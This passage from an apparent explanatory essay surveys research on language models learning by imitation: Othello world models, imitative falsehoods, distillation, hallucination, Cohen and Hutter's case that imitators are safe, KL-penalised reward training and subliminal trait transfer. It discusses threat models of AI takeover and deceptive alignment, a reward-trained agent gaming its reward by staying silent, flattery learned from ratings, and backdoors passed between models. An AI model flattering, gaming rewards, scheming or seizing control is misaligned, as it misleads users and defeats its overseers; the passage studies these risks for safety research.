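Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a world model inside a network using Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, so its position was much like the octopus's.

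In new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It couldn't have done this by memorising games. When the team removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and tested the model on games that began with that move, the error rate was only 0.02%.

To test whether Othello-GPT tracked the board, the team trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out what was on each square from the model's internal activity. At best, the probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe on an untrained model got about 26% wrong, so most of the information came from learning to predict moves.

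A network can contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether Othello-GPT used its information about the board, Li and colleagues altered its activity mid-calculation so that, according to the probe, one disc had changed colour. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or wrong move as an error. Its predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game.

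*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler representation behind these results. Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, and researchers can change the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic on this representation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them learned the board layout.

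This is good evidence that predicting symbols can lead a network to represent what the symbols describe. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello as an example of a system learning a hidden model of its target. But Othello is a very favourable case. A conversation about cooking determines very little about the kitchen, whereas a list of Othello moves determines the board completely, so predicting the moves is the same task as predicting what happens in the game.

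There is also evidence that such models learn less about the board than the probes suggest. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained on Othello would use the board for a new task. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the model on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that had led to the same board. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, while an identical network that had never learned Othello scored 0.708. Other types of network did better if they had learned the game, but none came close to 1.

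When the team instead trained a model to draw the board, it often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the model had learned enough of the board to predict legal moves. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who showed that the model's internal representation of the board affects which moves it predicts, but didn't show that the model can use that representation for anything else.

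Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The team looked for the formula that best fitted the model's answers and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance at all. A comparison system that was directly given the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The transformer could apply what it had learned to new orbits, but not to forces.

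### Common falsehoods

Even a model that represents the world well may not describe it truthfully, because its training rewards it for writing what people write. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the training text. Suppose that in 60% of the training texts that mention what follows a broken mirror, it is seven years of bad luck, and in the other 40% it is only broken glass. A base model learns that mix, as its training rewards it for doing. If a developer then has it always output the most likely answer, as Lin and colleagues did, it will give the superstition every time.

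"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, which raised the scores of models that said little. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

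In several families of models, the largest were the least truthful. The biggest model in one family was 17 percentage points less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked about the broken mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about glass, while the largest said it would bring bad luck. One would expect this if bigger models are better at imitating people. But the researchers had discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 reliably got right, so the questions were partly selected for its mistakes. To check whether the wording of the questions was the problem, they wrote ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, and the larger models did better on those.

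OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base model of GPT-4 did only slightly better than its predecessor on a multiple-choice version of the test, and that further training on human feedback produced a large improvement. This fits the view that imitation was the cause. The base model presumably had access to the facts already, and the extra training changed which of its possible answers it gave.

The multiple-choice scores need some caution, though. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without being shown the questions. The test's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that many of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other, so anyone who saw all the options at once could pick the odd one out. They released a new version to prevent this. The wording also gives answers away. *Judging by the cover* describes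 a formula that picks the true answer out of two 68.9% of the time, again without the question, using six surface features such as an answer's length and whether it starts with a negation.

A model could therefore score better on this test by learning that true answers tend to sound cautious. Human feedback might teach it this if raters prefer cautious answers.

### Sounding like a better model

Since 2023, many developers have trained models to imitate other models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained several small models on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

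The imitators had learned how ChatGPT writes, but on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, they did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explain how two types of reinforcement learning differ. Both answers begin with an overview, continue with a list and end with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly right and the imitator's is completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

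Gudibande and colleagues explain this by the quantity of data. The imitators were trained on perhaps a thousandth as much text as a model gets in pre-training. A model can learn from a few thousand conversations that ChatGPT often uses lists, because nearly all of them show this habit. But a given fact appears in a few of the conversations at most, and most facts appear in none. When the team instead trained a model on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs of one factual type, its accuracy on such questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's.

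Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has since produced much better results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions by its reasoning model R1. One of them solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American school students. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

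These findings conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek started from a much stronger base model and concentrated on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. R1's solutions also show each step, whereas the ChatGPT conversations mostly showed finished answers. The smaller models could use the copied methods on problems that weren't in their training data, so they had learned more than a style. But R1 had acquired those methods largely through reinforcement learning, and by imitating it, the smaller models learned them with less computation than discovering them would have taken.

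### Confident answers to unknown questions

In a 2023 lecture, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that demonstrating answers a model doesn't know teaches it to make things up, even when those answers are correct.

Suppose a trainer has 1,000 questions about when village bakeries opened. She looks up each opening year in the local records and writes answers such as "It opened in 1962." The model has only what it learned from web text, which is enough to answer 600 of the questions. For the other 400, the best it can do is spread its guess over about 50 years, giving each a probability of 0.02.

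For those 400 bakeries, the model's loss on the year is about 3.9 each time, and nothing it has learned can reduce this. It can easily reduce the loss on the other words, because every answer starts with "It opened in" and then names a year. The trainer never writes "I don't know", so training pushes the probability of that reply towards zero. The model learns to name a year firmly whether or not it has information about which year is right.

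Suppose the model then gets 1,000 new questions, with the same mix of ones it can and can't answer. It gets 600 right because it knows them and about 8 right by luck, and gives 392 false answers in the same tone. The trainer could have done better by testing the model first and writing "I don't know" as the training answer for the 400 questions it couldn't answer. If the model then learned to judge correctly, nine times out of ten, whether it can answer a question, it would give about 541 right answers and 39 wrong ones on the new questions, and decline the other 420.

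Copying the trainer's confidence was a mistake because she had the records and the model didn't. Similarly, the robot at the radiator couldn't feel the heat, but it copied an adult who could. The remedy also depends on the model having some internal sign of what information it has. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models can often predict whether they will answer a question correctly, though less well on unfamiliar kinds of task.

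If the trainer keeps going, the model can eventually memorise the 400 unknown years one by one. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested what happens then. They sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then trained copies of it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as they learned them, they gave more wrong answers to questions they could answer before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the copies had learned the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The experiment used one model and short factual questions, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is in ordinary training, where factual answers are mixed with other material.

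Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that some false answers come from pre-training itself. A person's name doesn't reveal her birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that mentions it. They showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text, as the loss encourages. The bound would not apply to a system that refused to answer whenever it was unsure, but such a system would imitate the training text less closely.

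Further training could teach models to refuse. Kalai and colleagues think that it often fails to do so because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test the bluffing bakery model gets 608 points and the careful one 541. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth

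*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake costs three points. The bluffing model's score falls to −568, and the careful one's to 424.

Imitation starts this problem, but a badly designed reward can keep it going, so replacing imitation with reinforcement learning would not be enough to solve it.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

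Text contains many definitions, so a model can learn to give them without learning to use them. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one of their examples, a model correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked whether it rhymes, answers that it doesn't.

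Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined. The reported failure rates were 55% for recognising and 40% each for producing and editing. The researchers doubled the error rate for recognising so that 100% would mean guessing, so the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong.

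Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one, so an examiner need only ask for the explanation. If models misunderstand in other ways, the examiner learns much less from their answers to the same question.

That may overestimate people. Students often memorise the definition of a concept such as a Nash equilibrium and then can't find one in a simple game, and the study has no comparison group of people who gave the definition and then tried the same tasks. Rhyme is also an awkward example, because a language model receives text in chunks that don't directly show how words sound. It could understand what a rhyme is and still be bad at recognising one, as a deaf reader might be. Most of the seven models also answered without extended reasoning,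 which newer models use to check their work.

The experiment still suggests that a correct definition is poor evidence that a language model can use a concept, so anyone who needs to know whether it can should test it on new cases. This also applies to the third ability in the definition of understanding, because a model that can explain why people should admit ignorance may still invent a date for a bakery when it doesn't know one.

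### A teapot for drawing circles

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued in 2023 that language models are good at passing on what people already know but poor at inventing. They see the models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, not as agents that find things out. To test this, they asked children aged three to seven, adults and several language models how to do a job without the usual tool.

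In one example, someone needs to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Rulers are associated with compasses and often mentioned with them in text, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%, while the models' scores ranged from under 10% to about 75%. When asked only which object goes best with a compass, the models scored much closer to people.

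The worst models behaved like systems that associate words. The best one, GPT-4, came fairly close to the children, even though probably few texts in its training data recommended drawing with a teapot. A base model might infer that a teapot would work from texts that mention its round bottom and others that describe tracing around a cup. GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback, so we can't tell from its score how much imitation alone contributed. All of these models are now old, and the results don't establish a limit on what current ones can do.

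Choosing from three options is also much easier than thinking of the teapot. At about the same time, Yufei Tian and colleagues made a harder test, with more than 1,600 practical problems that require using everyday objects in unusual ways. People did well on problems in familiar areas. GPT-4 attempted a wider range, but often proposed actions that were physically impossible. One would expect roughly this from a learner that has read about many tools but never used one, and also from Sutton's account, since the model's training never let it try an idea and see it fail.

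### Research mathematics and reinforcement learning

In 2026, AI systems have been producing new results in research mathematics. A correct proof is a hard test of whether a system can use the concepts it defines, because sounding like a mathematician is not enough to produce one. It would therefore be odd to conclude from the examples of the broken mirror or the rhyme scheme that such systems only repeat what they have read.

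But these systems had extensive reinforcement learning after their imitation training, much of it on problems with checkable answers. Their proofs therefore don't refute Bender and Koller, whose argument is about systems trained only on text. Sutton had already treated mathematics as a special case when Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In mathematics, a system can have the goal of finding a proof and can work out the consequences of its assumptions by itself, whereas it has to learn from experience what a stove does to a hand.

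Patel's answer resembles the argument for starting the playroom agents with imitation, which was that reinforcement learning would otherwise have had almost no successes to reward. He compares AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go starting from human games, with AlphaZero, which started from nothing. Both became better than any human, and AlphaZero was the stronger of the two. So imitation isn't necessary in Go, where even two players moving at random will finish a game and one of them will win, whereas random symbols practically never form a proof.

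A few experiments have tried to separate what the two kinds of training contribute. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning. The models with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved as many problems or more when given hundreds of attempts.

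A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, though somebody still has to pick out the right answer. Reinforcement learning might then raise the success rate to 60%, but the base model could already produce the solution. This fits Byrnes's view that most of a model's competence comes from imitation, and suggests that reinforcement learning mainly made these models use that competence reliably. However, developers often add worked solutions by other models to the training text, so modern base models don't imitate only people.

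Later that year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems it had failed on every attempt before that training. This suggests that the earlier result was partly due to how briefly developers had trained those models.

Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue separated the stages more cleanly in December 2025. They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model was trained on at each stage. Reinforcement learning gave a model new abilities only when the problems were slightly beyond what it had already mastered by predicting text. To apply its reasoning in a new kind of setting, the model needed at least a little exposure to that setting in pre-training. If this also holds for large models, the new proofs depended on both kinds of training.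 Testing that directly would mean retraining a frontier system with one stage changed, which few organisations could afford.

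## Whether imitating people makes an AI system safer

If a language model gets most of its competence by imitating people, it may also pick up some of their restraint. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this idea to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so it probably wouldn't do this.

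The argument covers only systems that learn to predict what people do. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous, because they are trained to be as competent as possible rather than to resemble people. The argument also largely leaves out smaller harms. People commit fraud and murder, and a good imitator might do so in the same situations.

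### Six ways an imitator might go wrong

Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause extinction anyway. In most of them, some part of the imitator acquires a goal of its own and takes over. Cohen and Hutter rewrote the arguments, mostly from blog posts and online discussions, so the people who first made them might not accept every step.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a person well can require decisions about what to think about. Whatever makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and seizing the world's computers might be the best way to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the decision-maker would first have to believe that its decisions affect the outside world. So far as it has experienced, those decisions have only changed a calculation inside one computer. The belief that they do nothing else fits that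 experience as well as the belief that they affect the outside world, and is simpler.

An imitator may need to know a lot about the world, including its computers, to predict people, but that knowledge isn't enough for its decision-making part to make a plan. That part also needs to know what would happen if it chose differently, which a description of the world as it is doesn't contain. It would have to assume a link between its choices and the world, even though that assumption had never helped it predict anything.

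One of the six arguments comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2016 said only that it might be correct. A good predictor compares many explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings somewhere else are generating the data, hoping that a predictor will copy them. They would match human behaviour until a crucial moment, then insert a harmful "mistake" for the predictor to repeat. To produce our data, these beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth exploiting. Cohen and Hutter answer that "the data come from a random world worth exploiting" is a simpler explanation than "beings are picking a random world worth exploiting", and fits the data equally well. A predictor that gives more weight to simpler explanations should therefore favour the one without the beings.

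David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a person would". An imitator might learn the simpler rule, and the best possible way to do almost anything may include taking control of everyone's resources. But no human goes that far to do a task well, even one who spends hours on the wording of a paper. An imitator clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice this.

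In a 2022 short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, an AI system comes to believe it is a character in the sort of story where a superintelligence destroys humanity, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so their stories don't contain plans that would work.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to imitate people making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree that it contains something like this ability, but they see no reason why the system would use it for its own ends. An imitator predicting the emails of someone who wants to buy computers might work out which messages would get her the computers, but it would do so in order to predict what she writes. It would need a further reason to carry out a plan that she would never have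 made. People are also fairly lazy planners, so predicting their plans doesn't require a planner that would use every available resource.

The sixth argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples are reinforcement learning agents. They argue that a scheming part of an imitator would have no reason to expect a later chance to act, since nothing in its task extends beyond the current prediction. They also argue that training would repurpose this part, which only approves the human-like answer every time. Training adjusts the network wherever this improves its predictions, so the part would end up doing something more useful, such as spotting exceptions.

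They admit that this last point is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network. The claim that a scheming part would have no idea of "later" may also be weaker for language models than for imitators in general, because the training text of language models now includes detailed accounts of how companies train and release them. These accounts make the missing belief easier to acquire, though a model that has learned them won't necessarily act on them.

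### What people would do with total power

None of these arguments addresses Cohen and Hutter's starting claim. Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, but this may be because nobody could, so it doesn't show that people would refuse the chance. Some people with overwhelming power would presumably use it to rule everyone else, and a faithful imitator of such a person might do so too.

One reply is that people usually gain power slowly, and that most people with ten million dollars would rather invest it safely than gamble it for a trillion. An imitator that suddenly tried to acquire a large share of the world's wealth would therefore be behaving oddly. But this caution again partly reflects what people can do, as well as what they want. A fair number might take the trillion if they could get it safely.

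If a system imitates people, that is decent evidence that it won't exterminate them, but weaker evidence that it won't dominate them. Tyrants dominate people, but they generally want subjects and admirers, and they have families. If the system is harmless only because it is no more capable than a person, it will stop being harmless as developers improve it or run a million copies at once.

### Predicting people may take more than being one

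In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that nothing limits a text predictor to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. He imagines a list on the internet where each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, then the primes themselves. A person can write an entry by multiplying 7,919 by 104,729. A system predicting the text is given 829,348,951 first and has to work out which primes come next, which is much harder. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do it. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists read their results off an instrument, while the predictor has to infer them from the description of the experiment.

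*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concludes that GPTs' training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained on it thought as humans do. The first claim seems right, but its implications for how the system thinks are less clear. Human brains also have to predict things beyond their abilities, such as the weather and other people, and this doesn't make them inhuman. A task can also be endlessly hard without any learner making much progress on it.

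Still, the argument weakens the reply to Branwen's story, because that reply assumed the imitator knows no more than a human author. An imitator that predicts a human author will write what the author would write, even if it could do better. But a user could bring out the extra ability with a prompt that looks like the start of a list of factorised numbers, and a developer could do so with reinforcement learning.

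A related argument is that predicting nice people doesn't make a system nice. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk by doing this, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. People often predict an angry friend by imagining being angry themselves, but this works because human brains are alike. A language model doesn't start with anything like a human brain, so it may predict anger or kindness in other ways. The supplement argues that a model trained only on kind words would only be performing kindness.

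That may be true, but Cohen and Hutter's argument is about behaviour. An actress who played a kind person in every situation, all her life, would do as much good as a kind person. Her character matters only if she has aims that could lead her to stop acting. Training a model only to predict gives it no obvious aims of this kind, as Cohen and Hutter's replies suggest, but training it with rewards might.

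### Rewarding a model for staying close to people

Developers usually train a base model further with rewards, which are imperfect. For example, a model rewarded for answers that people rate highly may learn to flatter them. As a precaution, developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from the base model. ChatGPT was trained with this penalty, though some later methods for training models to reason omit it.

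Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer *x*, π(*x*) the probability that the new policy gives to it, and *r*(*x*) its reward. Training tries to maximise

average *r* − β × average ln(π/*b*)

where both averages are over the answers that the new policy gives. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since ln(π/*b*) is ln π − ln *b*, this is the same as

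average *r* + β × average ln *b* + β × average (−ln π)

The middle term rewards answers to which the base model assigns high probability. (Strictly, it deducts less for them, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive.) Because the base model learned from people, this term rewards the new policy for sounding like a person, which makes it an imitation reward. The last term rewards variety and grows as the policy spreads its choices over more answers.

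A base model copies without being rewarded for it, but here the model is rewarded partly for imitating. The variety bonus also makes it a better imitator than the learner at the stove who got a point for each matching word and so did best by always saying "hot!" If "hot!" and "careful" bring the same reward here, the best policy is to use them in exactly the base model's ratio of nine to one.

To find the best policy in general, give each answer a weight

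*w*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

and let *Z* be the sum of the weights of all the answers. Then *r* + β ln *b* equals β ln *w*, so the whole objective is β times the average of ln(*w*/π). This can be rearranged as

β ln *Z* − β × average ln(π/(*w*/*Z*))

The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second part is the divergence of π from *w*/*Z*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are the same. The best policy is therefore

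π(*x*) = *b*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

Suppose β is 1 and the model can give either a flattering answer, with a base probability of 0.01, or an ordinary one, with a base probability of 0.99. If the flattering answer's reward is 2 higher, its weight is 0.01 × e², or 0.074, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary answer, and the best policy chooses it 7% of the time. If its reward is 5 higher, its weight is 1.48 and the best policy chooses it 60% of the time. If its reward is 10 higher, the best policy chooses it more than 99% of the time.

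The table shows the trade-off when flattery earns 5 and the ordinary answer earns nothing:

| How often the model flatters | Average reward | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the base model) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 60% (the best policy) | 3.00 | 2.09 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 4.61 | 0.39 |

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this is a form of Bayesian inference, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Strong enough evidence can overcome any starting belief except a probability of exactly zero, so an answer that the base model gives zero probability stays at zero however large the reward. The safety of the method therefore depends on which answers the base model rules out.

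### When the base model is only a guess about people

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty for departing from a base model may rule out far too little. Suppose a cook would never pour water on burning oil. A robot can't establish this from watching her for a month, so its model of her gives the action a probability of, say, 0.001. If a new policy also pours water with probability 0.001, it incurs no KL penalty for doing so, because it matches the model. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the cook's actual behavior, because her probability of pouring water is zero.

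A probability of 0.001 wouldn't matter much if the robot only imitated, but a reward can raise it, as in the flattery example. Cohen and colleagues prove that even with an ideal imitator, a reward can raise such probabilities a great deal. Their imitator considers every computer program that could have generated the demonstrator's behaviour and gives each one an initial weight that halves with every extra bit of length.

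Suppose we add a rule such as "from the year 2030 onwards, do whatever earns the most reward" to any program that predicts the cook well. The new program makes the same predictions as the original until 2030, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights. If the rule takes 30 bits, the new program has 2⁻³⁰ times the original's weight, or about a billionth.

An imitator acting on its own would switch to maximising reward about once in a billion tries. But a reinforcement learning agent can choose to switch, and the KL penalty charges it only once, because after the switch its behaviour is just what the longer program predicts. The charge is at most about 30 bits, or 21 in the natural units of the flattery example. If β is 1 and switching earns one extra point of reward per step, the agent has made up the cost after 21 steps. A rule of 1,000 bits would take 693 steps. (These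 lengths are invented, and real ones would depend on the programming language.)

According to the theorem, whenever something happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and has only a small total divergence from the imitator. The divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the goal, plus some overhead for the calculation. It doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting or how careful the demonstrator was.

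More data helps, but extremely slowly. Simple events stop being new once they occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous amounts of data.

This fits Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitators are safe. A one-in-a-billion chance of ruthless behaviour is tolerable in a system that samples its actions from its predictions, but dangerous in one that searches those predictions for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The theorem doesn't show that an agent will find such a policy, or that the policy will do harm. To support those two claims, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that an agent could get nearly the maximum reward only by taking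 control of the reward and preventing people from interfering.

### A teacher who says nothing

No real system can consider every possible program, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of the base model played a student, and the agent they trained played the teacher. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. They set a limit of either 10 or 20 natural units on the agent's total divergence from the base model over a conversation, instead of using a fixed penalty.

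With the larger limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward model scored an empty reply as a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies before the conversation reached its maximum length. With the smaller limit, the agent couldn't stay completely silent, but it moved almost as far toward silence as the limit allowed.

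Most of the agent's divergence from the base model came from the first few empty replies. After several in a row, the base model assigns a high probability to more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Much as in the theorem, the divergence comes mainly from the switch to a simple pattern. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the limits on divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as before under the smaller limit and more frequent under the larger one.

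A divergence of 10 roughly means behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent differed more from real people than from the base model, which imitates them. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching better than the smaller-limit agent's 85% of the time and better than the larger-limit agent's 89% of the time.

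Silence is a mild failure, similar to the empty ways of earning an imitation reward that other designers have run into. The experiment used only one base model and one crude reward. The researchers also say it leaves part of the theory untested, because the high reward isn't what makes silence simple. But the agent did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, while staying within a fairly strict limit.

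### Asking when unsure

They propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I *might not* do". The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help.

For example, suppose the oil in a pan catches fire and the robot has three plausible models of the cook:

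| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the heat | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cover the pan | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pour water on it | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.80, so the robot asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. Its probability of pouring water is zero, whatever the reward. If it averaged the three models instead, that probability would be about 0.07, and a reward could raise it.

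If one of the plausible models is correct, the lowest probability is never higher than the cook's own, so staying close to the cautious imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the cook. Cohen and colleagues also cite a proof that the requests for help become rarer, in the sense that cubing the probability of asking at each step and adding up the cubes over all time gives a finite total. A robot can meet this condition and still ask often. If it asks with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, it makes about 200 requests in its first 10,000 steps.

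Unlike the fixed recordings that caused the cloned robots' errors, this method would let a system detect when it lacks knowledge, which is part of what understanding requires. But nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic system. Comparing several networks, as EnsembleDAgger does, would approximate it roughly, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the networks might all make the same one.

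The remedy also limits what a system can achieve. People might want an AI system to cure malaria by steps no human would think of, but a rule against doing anything a person might not do would forbid many of those steps. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for a system that is somewhat better than people and not catastrophic.

### Traits that the data don't show

Models imitate other models as well as people. Developers often train a model on another model's outputs, as DeepSeek did, and this can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data.

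In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on these sequences, which never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes picked up the obsession and might reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model.

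This transfer of traits usually requires that the teacher and student come from the same base model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), one group found that much of the effect depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. When the group excluded these tokens from training, the transfer mostly disappeared. Another group found that an instruction such as "you love cats" has much the same effect on a model as adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar set. That would explain why the teacher and student need the same base model, since the same numbers would probably have a different effect in an unrelated network.

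Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small addition to it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions another group that also found the effect only with this kind of training. The paper considers this dependence part of how the effect works, not an artefact. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its own service trains models, so the results with GPT-4o don't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA. Even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it matters in practice because many developers use LoRA.

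The requirement that the models share a base model may also have exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a recent result in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

Models can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones such as a liking for cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that other studies have transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, each student became the next one's teacher, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly over several generations. A developer who removed every suspicious sentence from the data might therefore still pass on a teacher's faults.

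It is less clear that students acquire the teacher's preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most experiments use teachers that like something, such as owls, so a student that keeps naming owls may have learned to favour them or only to mention them. The distinction matters for a trait like deception, since a model that often mentions deception is less worrying than one that deceives. The paper also describes a way to identify such traits from how training changed the student, without access to the data.

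Human demonstrators don't share a base model with the systems that imitate them, so this risk mainly concerns models that learn from other models built on the same base model. Cohen and Hutter's argument is also weaker for such models because it assumes that a good imitation resembles a human. A model that perfectly imitates a reinforcement learning agent will act like that agent.

### Byrnes on where niceness comes from

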